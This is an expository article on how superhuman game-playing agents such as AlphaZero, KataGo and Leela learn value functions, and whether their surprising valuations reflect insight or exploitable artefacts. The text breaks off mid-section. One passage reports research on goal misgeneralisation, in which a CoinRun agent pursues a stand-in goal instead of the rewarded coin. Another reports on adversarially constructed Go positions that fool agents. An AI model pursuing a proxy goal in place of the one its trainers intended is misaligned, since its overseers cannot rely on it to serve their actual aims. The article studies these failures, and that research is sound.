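# Learned value functions of superhuman game-playing agents: strategic insight or exploitable artefact

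## How a game-playing agent learns what a position is worth

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, a value function gives the expected result from a situation, assuming a particular way of playing from there. In a board game, the situation is a position and the result is a win, a draw or a loss. Chess and Go programs cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so they need a value function to evaluate the positions where they stop.

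For decades people wrote the value function by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997, judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, used no such features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it started with random moves, given only the rules, and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It then beat a champion program in each game. Two open-source programs, Leela Chess Zero in chess and KataGo in Go, use the same method. Much of the research on learned values uses one of them, since anyone can download and examine their networks.

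These agents are superhuman in that they reliably beat the best people in ordinary games, but their value estimates often contradict expert judgement. When AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, for example, commentators took its Move 37 for a mistake. A surprising estimate might reflect something true about the game that people had missed, or it might be a by-product of training that a clever opponent could exploit. Deciding which requires knowing what the estimate predicts.

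### Values and the players they belong to

A *state*, s, holds everything about the present that bears on the rest of the game. In chess that means the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights and how often the position has occurred. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives each legal move a probability. The *reward* is the payoff under the rules. AlphaZero's reward is zero until the game ends, and then the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value function of a policy is the average result when play continues from s with that policy:

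$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,z \mid s\,]$$

The *action value*, Q^π(s, a), is the same average when the player first plays the move a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it. V^π(s) is the sum of the action values, each weighted by the probability that the policy chooses that move.

The *optimal value*, V*(s), is the result when both sides play perfectly. It depends on the game alone and on nobody's habits. Since one side's gain is the other side's loss, it obeys a simple recursion, in which s_a is the position after move a, valued from the opponent's side:

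$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\,[-V^{*}(s_a)]$$

In a small enough game, a computer can apply this formula backwards from the finished positions to the opening. Chess and full-size Go are far too large for this.

Suppose a chess position contains a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate, and every other move loses. The position's optimal value is +1. Its value is 0 for a player who finds the sacrifice half the time, and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for one who finds it once in ten tries. All three values are correct, so a learned value that differs from the optimal value is not necessarily a mistake. It may be an accurate forecast for imperfect players.

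Values between −1 and 1 can be converted into the expected score that chess players use, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If w, d and l are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, then v = w − l, and the expected score is w + d/2, which equals (v + 1)/2. A value of 0.2 means an expected score of 60%. The same value could describe either a position that White wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, or one that White wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws.

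### Temporal-difference learning

The plainest way to estimate V^π is to play many games from a position and average the results. Sutton, in the 1988 article that introduced temporal-difference methods, pointed out that a learner of predictions needs no teacher, because the sequence of events supplies the examples. A temporal-difference method does not even wait for the sequence to end. It moves the estimate for one position a little towards the estimate for the next:

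$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here s′ is the next position and α is the step size, which sets how far each correction goes. In this example, values are winning probabilities between 0 and 1. If the current position is valued at 0.60, the next at 0.70, and α is 0.1, its new value is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. A learner that waited for the final result would change it to 0.64 after a win or 0.54 after a loss.

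The temporal-difference step is smaller and steadier, but it depends on the 0.70 estimate being accurate. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads back to the positions that lead there. Learning from final results avoids this problem, but each result is affected by all the luck and blunders in the rest of the game.

For noughts and crosses, the learner can store its values in a table with one entry per position. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, so TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program of the early 1990s, used a neural network instead. The network has far fewer adjustable parameters than the game has positions, so correcting the value of one position shifts the values of many others. This lets the program judge positions it has never seen, but it also means that an error in judging one position can spread to others.

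### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, p, and the value head gives a single number, v, between −1 and 1. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are noise. Training then repeats the following cycle, with the settings that Silver and colleagues report:

1. The current network plays a game against itself. Before each move the program runs 800 simulations of a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Random noise in the move probabilities at the starting point of the search makes it try moves that the policy head would neglect.
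2. The program counts how often the search visited each legal move and picks a move at random in proportion to the counts. With 400, 300 and 100 visits for three moves, it plays them with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.
3. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z. Each position now has two labels: the visit shares from its search, and the result from the point of view of the side to move.
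4. An optimiser adjusts the parameters so that the policy head comes closer to the visit shares and the value head comes closer to the result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that the optimiser reduces in step 4 is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value head. The second penalises the policy head for giving low probability to moves that the search visited often (**π** here stands for the visit shares). The third keeps the parameters θ small. Training took nine hours and 44 million games in chess, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games, and 34 hours and 21 million games in Go.

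The policy head learns from the search, while the value head learns from game results. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if positions that look alike to the network led to 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, the best output is 0.5. The value head therefore estimates the average result of AlphaZero's own self-play, including exploratory moves, rather than the result of perfect play. The labels are also coarse, because a winning position is recorded as a loss if the program makes a losing mistake forty moves later. Over millions of games, the effects of such mistakes average out if the mistakes are random. But a mistake that both sides always make cannot be detected from the results, because neither side ever exploits it.

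Leela Chess Zero's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which removes the ambiguity of a single number, according to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. A network can also learn from stored self-play games instead of generating new ones as it trains. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the Leela network it starts from was trained this way, with the policy head fitted to visit counts and the value head to results. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, also used stored games. They took games from an April 2024 training run, kept only those played after playing strength had levelled off, and trained new networks on them. In their first experiments, the type of network that had played the stored games made almost no difference to final strength. A value head trained this way reflects how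 an earlier network played with search, in games the new network took no part in.

### What tree search does to an estimate

Each simulation of the search walks down the tree from the current position. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest total of

$$\bar{v}_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here v̄_a is the average of all evaluations so far below move a, p_a is the move's probability from the policy head, n_a is the number of visits to that move, n is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets the weight of exploration. The search visits a move because its results so far are good, or because the policy head favours it and the search has hardly tried it yet. When the search reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it once, and the search adds that value to the average for each move on the way back up, reversing the sign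 each time the turn changes. For checkmates and other finished games, the search uses the exact result instead of the network. In match play, the program then plays the most visited move.

Search can correct an error in the value head's ratings. In a made-up example, White has three moves, A, B and C, and the value head rates the positions after them at +0.30, +0.10 and −0.20 for White. White would play A on these ratings alone, but A loses a rook to a reply that the +0.30 rating doesn't reflect. The next three visits below A reach that reply and return −0.50, −0.60 and −0.60. The average for A drops to (0.30 − 0.50 − 0.60 − 0.60)/4 = −0.35, so B now has the highest value and gets most of the further visits.

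If the value head misjudges the positions below A in the same way, the three visits return +0.25, +0.35 and +0.30, and the average stays at +0.30. A thousand more visits with the same error would make the wrong estimate look more reliable without correcting it. The policy head can also keep the search from finding the error. If it gives Black's strong reply a probability of 0.001, then with c = 2 and 400 visits to the other replies, the exploration bonus for that move is 2 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.04. The search will not try the move while another reply has a modestly better average.

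Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because errors in the estimates tend to cancel out. Older chess programs used minimax, which assumes that each side always plays its best move and so passes one extreme estimate up the tree. If three positions with a true value of 0 receive estimates of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, taking the maximum gives +0.4, while averaging gives 0. Silver and colleagues offered this as an explanation of why a neural network works well with their kind of search, but did not test it separately. The errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low.

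Both outcomes occur in real agents. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a Go position on an 11×11 board that Black is winning. Their agent gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% with 512 visits and 6.5% with 2,048. The extra search corrected the error, but the evaluation at 512 visits was confident and wrong. In chess, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's policy head prefers a wrong move. In the training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. The value head helped, since in 97.0% of the puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the policy head's choice.

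### Raw value, searched value and win rate

People use "the AI's evaluation" for at least three quantities. The raw value is the value head's output for one position, without search. The searched value is the average after some number of visits, and it means little without that number, as the Go position above shows. The observed win rate comes from real games and depends on who played them.

AlphaZero's 100-game match against the 2016 champion version of the chess program Stockfish, at one minute per move, illustrates the last point. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for an average result of 0.28, or a score of 64%. It averaged 0.50 with White and 0.06 with Black. Experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, which would make the optimal value 0. These figures are consistent because each applies to a different pair of players. Similarly, a display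 that gives White "80%" estimates the result of games between copies of the program, so a human with White would not necessarily win four games in five.

The numbers in older chess programs were of another kind altogether. Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish worked at the time of the match. Its evaluation was a weighted sum,

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$$

where φ(s) lists features that programmers had defined: material, the squares on which the pieces stand, mobility and trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety, the pair of bishops and others. Hand tuning and automatic tuning together set the weights w. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. An extra knight might add 300, an exposed king might take away 120 and active pieces might add 20, for a total of +200.

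Such a sum is only reliable in quiet positions, so the program first played out pending captures and checks. It compensated for the crude formula with speed, examining about 70 million positions per second, against 80,000 for AlphaZero. A person can see exactly why the total came to +200 and object that the king is in more danger than the formula allows, but AlphaZero's value head has no separate terms to dispute. The match's resignation rules reflected the programs' different units. Stockfish resigned after ten consecutive moves at −900 centipawns, and AlphaZero resigned when its estimated win rate fell to 5%.

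A hand-written evaluation also misses whatever its programmers left out and misjudges whatever they weighted wrongly. These are human errors, and they can be inspected because the factors and weights are written down. When a learned value differs from an expert's judgement, it comes with no list of reasons to compare with the expert's.

### How researchers measure "superhuman"

The simplest evidence of a program's strength is a match against strong people. Few such matches take place now because the outcome is rarely in doubt, so researchers rely on ratings. The Elo system converts results into points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. Some programs have a known or estimated rating on a human scale. Researchers rate the others by having the programs play each other and adding the resulting point differences to those ratings.

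Tseng and colleagues compared Go agents with the highest rating that any human had reached on one ranking site by May 2024, which was 3877. They estimated the rating of a 2022 KataGo network with one visit per move at 2738. A later KataGo network with 64 visits per move was 1,213 points stronger, which puts it at 3951, above the human record. An agent that they had trained themselves was rated 3863 with 32,768 visits and 3974 with 65,536. The check of these estimates against human players was small. The same agent, in a setup that weakened it somewhat, won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening sequence.

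A rating thus describes a network combined with a given amount of search. Monroe and colleagues removed the search from Leela and let one network choose its moves in two ways. The network was rated 2374 when it played the policy head's first choice, and 2466 when it tried each legal move and played the one with the best value. Monroe and colleagues put the strongest human players at around 3000, though the scales are only loosely comparable because the network's ratings come from games between programs. Still, the value head without search appears much weaker than the best humans. "Superhuman" properly describes the whole engine, so an expert who disagrees with a raw value is not necessarily disagreeing with a superhuman player.

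A high rating also does not mean perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reserves that term for an agent that picks an optimal move in every legal position. A rating averages over the positions that come up against ordinary opponents, so an agent can misjudge a whole class of positions and keep its rating as long as no opponent steers the game into them.

### The rules of Go in brief

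Some of the most telling cases come from Go, in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19×19. Stones never move once placed. A stone's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning that the opponent can capture it next move. Most rule sets also include a superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives some points to compensate for moving second.

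A group *lives* if the opponent can never capture it. It usually does so by enclosing two separate empty points, or *eyes*. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties, so the rules forbid the move or make it pointless. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group, or by capturing the stones around it in a race where each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. A group that can do none of these is dead, even while it remains on the board. Much of the skill in judging a Go position is recognising which groups are alive well before any capture takes place.

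In a *ladder*, one player keeps putting a group in atari and the other keeps extending it. Each extension gains a second liberty, and the next atari takes it away. The pattern zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where the fleeing group dies. If a friendly stone already stands in its path, the group connects to it and escapes, usually leaving the attacker's position badly weakened. Every move is forced, so a beginner can trace the sequence across the board. But a value head has to judge the position without playing the sequence out, and the result may depend on one stone at the far side of the board and a capture dozens of moves away.

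## Why learned valuations differ from human ones

Some disagreements between an agent and an expert arise because they estimate different things. A Go player usually estimates the score, while AlphaZero's value head estimates the average result, so their valuations can differ even when both are right. Other disagreements arise because the agent or the expert is wrong.

### Winning chances and margins

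Suppose one Go move wins by a single point 95% of the time and another wins by twenty points 90% of the time. On AlphaZero's scale the first move is worth 0.90 and the second 0.80, so AlphaZero ranks the first higher. A person who judges the position by expected score will probably prefer the second. Since only winning matters under the rules, the first move is better, provided AlphaZero's percentages are accurate.

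Rewarding an agent for its margin of victory can lead it to take needless risks. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a search that averages scores can favour a small chance of a huge win over a near-certain win by half a point. In *Leela Zero Score* (2022), Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward on a 9×9 board, using 1.4 million self-play games and the code of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. A strong amateur on the team beat the agent 14–1. In several balanced games, it lost because it tried too aggressively to enlarge a narrow lead. Its training had stalled early, though, so the reward may not explain all of its weakness.

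The win-or-loss reward also has a drawback, because it gives an agent no reason to prefer one winning move to another. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An AlphaZero agent prolonged a game it could have finished sooner, because every available move had a value above 0.99. In Go, *SAI* (2019) describes a blind review of 40 won games by two strong amateurs. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of 20 games for SAI, a program set to aim for high scores, but in only 11 of 20 for Leela Zero. Leela Zero nevertheless won more often.

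Slack moves of this kind are harmless only while the agent's estimates are right. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that they occasionally lose enough of an advantage to change the result. An expert may therefore have good reason to object to such a move, and a preference between two moves rated 0.993 and 0.996 is weak evidence about Go. Pasqualini and colleagues explain that KataGo instead maximises a mixture of the winning chance and a function of the score.

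### Who plays on

Suppose one line of play wins if the player finds ten exact moves, but any mistake loses. A human who finds each move with probability 0.95 wins about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while an agent that finds each with probability 0.999 wins about 99% of the time. If a quieter line gives either of them a 75% chance of winning, only the human should choose it.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, measured how much this matters in chess. They retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from online human games, with the players' ratings as an extra input, so that its value head predicted the result if people of a given rating played on. They then had simulated humans finish games after either the move this network valued most or Stockfish's choice. Compared with Stockfish's choice, the network's move raised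 the win rate by more than two percentage points for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400.

Twenty real players then continued 600 games from selected positions against the network's imitation of a human opponent. For players rated below 2000, the human-value move did significantly better than Stockfish's, by more than 35 points in the weakest group. Among the strongest players, the two moves did equally well. The researchers had picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, so the large gaps are not typical of ordinary chess. Even so, the engine's best move was often the wrong advice for a weaker player.

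Experts also count on their opponents' mistakes. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forces an immediate draw with a pawn move. A grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because others kept some winning chances at no risk. AlphaZero valued all the drawing moves equally because it had learned by playing itself. The grandmaster's judgement was better for a game against a person, but AlphaZero's was adequate for playing itself, so a disagreement like this doesn't show which of them understands the position better.

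### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Self-play gives an agent far more experience than any person could gather, but only of positions that its own play leads to. If a certain pawn structure turned up in one game in a million, AlphaZero's 44 million training games in chess would contain it about 44 times. With losses scored as −1 and wins as +1, and both about equally common, the average of those 44 results would have a standard error of 0.15. Some of the games would also date from early training, when AlphaZero still played badly. These results would be too few and too unreliable to settle the structure's value, so the value head would also have to extrapolate from positions that the network represents similarly.

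A game of 80 positions gives the policy head 80 separate searches to learn from, but gives the value head only one result, repeated 80 times. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this shortage of independent results can slow the value head's training.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for value errors in noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position. Their AlphaZero agent learned to play optimally, but its value head was still wrong about many positions, and in some it confidently predicted a loss for the side that could force a win. The errors were largest in positions the agent had visited rarely or never. Sometimes the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted defeat. AlphaZero's training rewards the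 accuracy of each head but not agreement between them, and search masked the contradiction in actual play.

An agent can also lose knowledge it once had. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an AlphaZero Go agent that assigned a value of 1.0, a certain win, to nearly full boards where it was losing. The paper suggests that self-play produced such boards only at the very start of training, and that the network later forgot what they led to. In one case, the value fell to 0.23 with enough search.

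Value functions sometimes judge rare positions accurately, however. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) studied the draft in Heroes of the Storm, a video game in which two teams of five choose their characters, called heroes, from a pool of 90 before the match. They trained a value function on 1.94 million human drafts and used it in a tree search. A trio of heroes that people had fielded together fewer than 25 times appeared in 63% of the search's teams, compared with 5% of human teams. The researchers checked the value function on 260,539 later games between people. About 92% of the benefit it predicted from combinations of heroes appeared in the results of rare teams, and 87% in those of common ones.

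People had chosen all the teams in that check, so it is weaker evidence about the teams the search invented. But the search had mostly stayed at the edge of the data, and only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that nobody had played. Learned values are therefore most reliable in positions that self-play visits constantly, where they are based on more games than an expert's judgement is. They may still be reliable slightly outside those positions, but further out an expert who reasons from the rules has the advantage.

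### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose twenty moves all give a winning chance of exactly 0.50, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the twenty averages about 0.69, because it belongs to the move the agent overestimates most. Using the highest estimate as the value of the position therefore overstates the winning chance by about 0.19 on average.

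This bias compounds in Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values directly. In a one-player game its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where r is the immediate reward and γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. It is the temporal-difference update with the highest action value at the next state in place of that state's value. In the example, the update passes 0.69 back to the previous state instead of 0.50. That inflated value then competes in another maximum one step earlier. Overestimates win these competitions more often than underestimates do, so they spread further, as *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors from any source can have this effect, even when the estimates are correct on average.

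Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the move and the other to supply its value. If their errors are independent, the value of the chosen move in the example averages 0.50, its true value. The method can underestimate when the moves differ in value. If one move is truly worth 0.60 and the rest 0.50, the first set will sometimes pick a 0.50 move, and the average will fall below 0.60. The usual version for neural networks removes only part of the original overestimation, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still treats inflated values as a cause of unstable training in video games with frequent rewards.

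AlphaZero's value head avoids this loop because it learns from finished games, but AlphaZero's search also looks for the highest value. Suppose the value head badly overrates a random 1% of positions and is accurate about the rest. Among twenty otherwise equal moves, the search will choose one that leads to an overrated position whenever there is at least one such move, which happens 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of the time. Deeper search tends to smooth out isolated errors like these, as *A0C* (2018) suggests.

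Choosing the option with the highest estimate can only make a valuation less trustworthy, but the loss was small in the drafting game that Segan and colleagues studied. Among the 10% of human teams with the largest claimed benefit from combining heroes, the actual win rate was about 1.45 percentage points below the prediction, for rare and common teams alike. They also built simulated versions of the game in which they knew every team's true value. Giving the search the true values made its teams 1.6 points stronger. Errors in the value function had therefore made the search miss some good choices, but when they retrained the function inside a simulation, the search did not systematically overestimate its chances of winning. The same effect occurs in people, since an expert who picks the most promising of several moves also tends to pick one that looked better than it was.

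### What the network finds hard to compute

Many Go networks are convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board from a small block around it, typically three points by three. Suppose a group's survival depends on a liberty at the far end of a winding chain of 40 stones. If information travels along the chain one stone per layer, it takes about 40 layers to arrive. A person can follow the stones and count. A network that never learned to do this has to rely on local signs that a group is safe. These signs usually work, but superhuman Go programs misjudge some groups that encircle others, for instance. Attention layers, which newer chess networks use, let each square use information from any other in a single step, though the network still has to learn the right calculation.

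Other properties are hard because a tiny change in the position reverses the result. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which is a handicap when one extra counter turns a win into a loss, as in the game of Nim. Chess tactics can be just as sensitive, and *Impartial Games* (2022) includes a forced mate in two that any competent player would spot but that the network misjudges without search. A short search corrects that error, but not errors about a chain or a count whose consequences lie dozens of moves away.

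A standard network also isn't built to give a position the same value when the board is rotated or reflected, even though the game is unchanged. Grupen and colleagues found that their agent's values differed between such positions. They reduced these differences by adding to the training data whichever transformed copy of a position had the value furthest from the original's. Together with a change that made the agent sometimes choose its moves by value, this cut the average value error by up to 55%. Even a weak human player is therefore a better judge than the network when a valuation depends on exact counting or symmetry.

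### Hidden information

In chess, the best move leads to the position with the highest value. That rule fails in games such as poker and Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of their opponent's pieces. In a simplified poker hand with 100 in the pot, a player with worthless cards can give up, which is worth 0, or bluff by betting 100. The bluff wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 100 if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds 70% of the time, the bluff is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. If the opponent folds 30% of the time, the same bluff with the same cards is worth −40.

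The opponent's best reply depends in turn on how often the player bluffs. A call risks 100 to win 200, so it is profitable when more than a third of the bets are bluffs. A player who sees the value of 40 and always bluffs will soon meet an opponent who always calls, and each bluff will then lose 100. The two strategies are in equilibrium when a third of the bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time. Bluffing and giving up are then both worth 0, but the player still has to mix them in the right proportion, which cannot be worked out from the values alone. Always taking the highest-valued action is therefore unsound when information is hidden, as *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out for Stratego.

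Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, add that a decision's value depends on earlier play, because what a player did before, and would have done with other pieces, determines what the opponent can infer. Their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, uses a separate network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of those pieces, plays out the candidate moves under each and estimates their values. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves, instead of automatically playing the highest-valued one. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

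A fixed value for a card or a piece can only be an average over the situations in which people usually meet it. An agent that has learned how values shift with both sides' strategies can judge better than a person who relies on fixed values. But its values assume a particular opponent, so a person who knows that the actual opponent never folds has good reason to value a bluff less than the agent does.

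### Learning a stand-in for the goal

A value function can be accurate throughout training and still track something that merely coincides with reward. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

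The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated values, much like a policy head and a value head. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on images with and without a visible coin. Values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and went through it all 114 times. Trained on the same reward, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

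More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training levels are varied enough to teach the true goal instead of a stand-in. Training only finds a policy within some tolerance of the best. If the two goals diverge on too small a share of levels, a policy that always follows the stand-in can still fall within that tolerance. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the right goal only when about 10% of levels separated the two goals, and in the third about 1%. Training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell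 furthest short of the best possible result needed fewer. The strongest version succeeded when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it relied on an exact solution of every maze, which nobody has for chess or Go. In one game, a version that estimated the best possible result did worse than ordinary training.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the related case of agents that learn to pursue two objects one after the other.

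Chess and Go agents are trained on the actual result of the game, but their value heads can still rely on a feature that merely accompanies winning in self-play. Suppose such a feature makes the value head predict a certain win (+1) instead of a certain loss (−1) in one training position in 1,000. The squared error there is 4, which adds only 0.004 to the average, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who can produce such positions at will could cause the error in every game. A person who knows what the game is about has some protection against being misled by such a feature when conditions change.

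### Where human judgement goes wrong

Many human valuations are rules of thumb that players learn as children and rarely test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on one such rule in Go, that a shoulder hit belongs only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo broke it with Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Silver also recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, found all the standard human corner sequences and then replaced some of them with its own. Its training thus independently supported most of the human tradition, but not all of it. Human tradition shares a weakness with self-play, because once players consider a move bad, they stop playing it and get no results that could correct their judgment. Poker professionals, for example, long avoided very large bets because they associated them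 with weak players.

Experts also tend to avoid risk. A player who takes a certain draw, worth half a point, instead of a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss gives up a tenth of a point on average. Dharna and colleagues report a case from Diplomacy, a war game for several players, in which an agent called Diplodocus, playing Germany, often built a navy at the start and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought that copying this opening would probably improve the average result of experienced players, Zijlstra included, but disliked throwing away games that might otherwise go well. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants consistent results. The opening also worked partly because most human players of France saw no threat in a German fleet and did not attack, so its value could fall once they learn to attack.

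A third source of error is that people try only a narrow range of options. In the Heroes of the Storm data, 63% of human teams matched a five-hero combination that had already appeared in the training games, compared with 5% of the search's teams. Segan and colleagues tested the effect of this caution by barring the search from building rare trios of heroes. In their simulations, the ban made its teams 2.6 points weaker, and even a search given every team's true value lost 3.0 points. The estimates are less certain for unusual teams than for ordinary ones, but they suggest that people were leaving good combinations unused. Nine highly ranked players compared the search's drafts with drafts by programs that stayed close to human habits, and they preferred the human-like ones, although programs of that kind were about 19 points weaker than the search in the simulations.

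## What would count as insight and what as an artefact

When an agent and an expert disagree about a position, the agent's record of wins can support some claims about its valuation but not others. A valuation is a *strategic insight* if it is correct for reasons that hold across positions and opponents, including where experts had judged otherwise. It is an *artefact* if it comes from the training process or the network's design rather than the game, and fails when conditions change.

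### The argument from winning

The case for insight runs as follows:

1. The agent reliably beats every expert.
2. It chooses its moves by its valuations.
3. Valuations that had nothing to do with the game could not produce such results.
4. So the valuations track something true about the game.

Go supplies good examples. According to Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), professionals generally believed before AlphaGo that human play was approaching perfection. AlphaGo then benefited from leaving standard corner sequences before professionals considered them finished. It also played repeatedly along the second line from the edge, which is the route to defeat according to a proverb. Dharna and colleagues conclude from cases like these that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge. Kahn goes further in *Chess and Antirealism*, arguing that because the best human chess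 players cannot beat the best programs, there is good reason to think that these players don't understand how to make winning moves.

The argument is convincing for an agent's valuations taken together, but not for any one of them. Suppose a wrong valuation comes up in one game in 500 and always loses that game. An agent that would otherwise win 99% of its games now wins 98.8%, a difference too small to notice in a 100-game match. The policy head or the search may also have contributed more to a winning move than a surprising valuation did.

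### The argument from untested positions

The case against starts from the limits of ordinary games:

1. Ordinary games test valuations only in the positions that they reach.
2. In those positions, a shortcut can do as well as a sound rule.
3. So a winning record cannot show which of the two the agent has learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, and testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not show which. When the researchers changed the layout, the network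 did no better than guessing, because it had learned location.

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were using a shortcut, the smell of the paint. They recommend adapting Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, so that a system is not credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. The temptation to credit systems with such abilities is strong. *Learning to Play* (2026) remarks that AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of the standard corner sequences makes it hard not to think of the program as a human being. But the canon only helps if someone can name a shortcut that would produce the same results, and there may be no such candidate for a particular surprising move in Go.

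Ordinary games also reach a wider range of positions than the second argument implies. Stockfish evaluated and searched positions so differently from AlphaZero that their match probably reached many positions AlphaZero's self-play would have avoided. Valuations that reflected only self-play habits would have done badly in those positions. Still, Stockfish was trying to play good chess rather than looking for one particular weakness in AlphaZero.

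### Features that predict but break

A shortcut can contain real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied pictures with changes too small for people to see that nevertheless make a network give the wrong answer. They call a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

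The feature is *robustly* useful if some correlation survives even the most harmful change δ from an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

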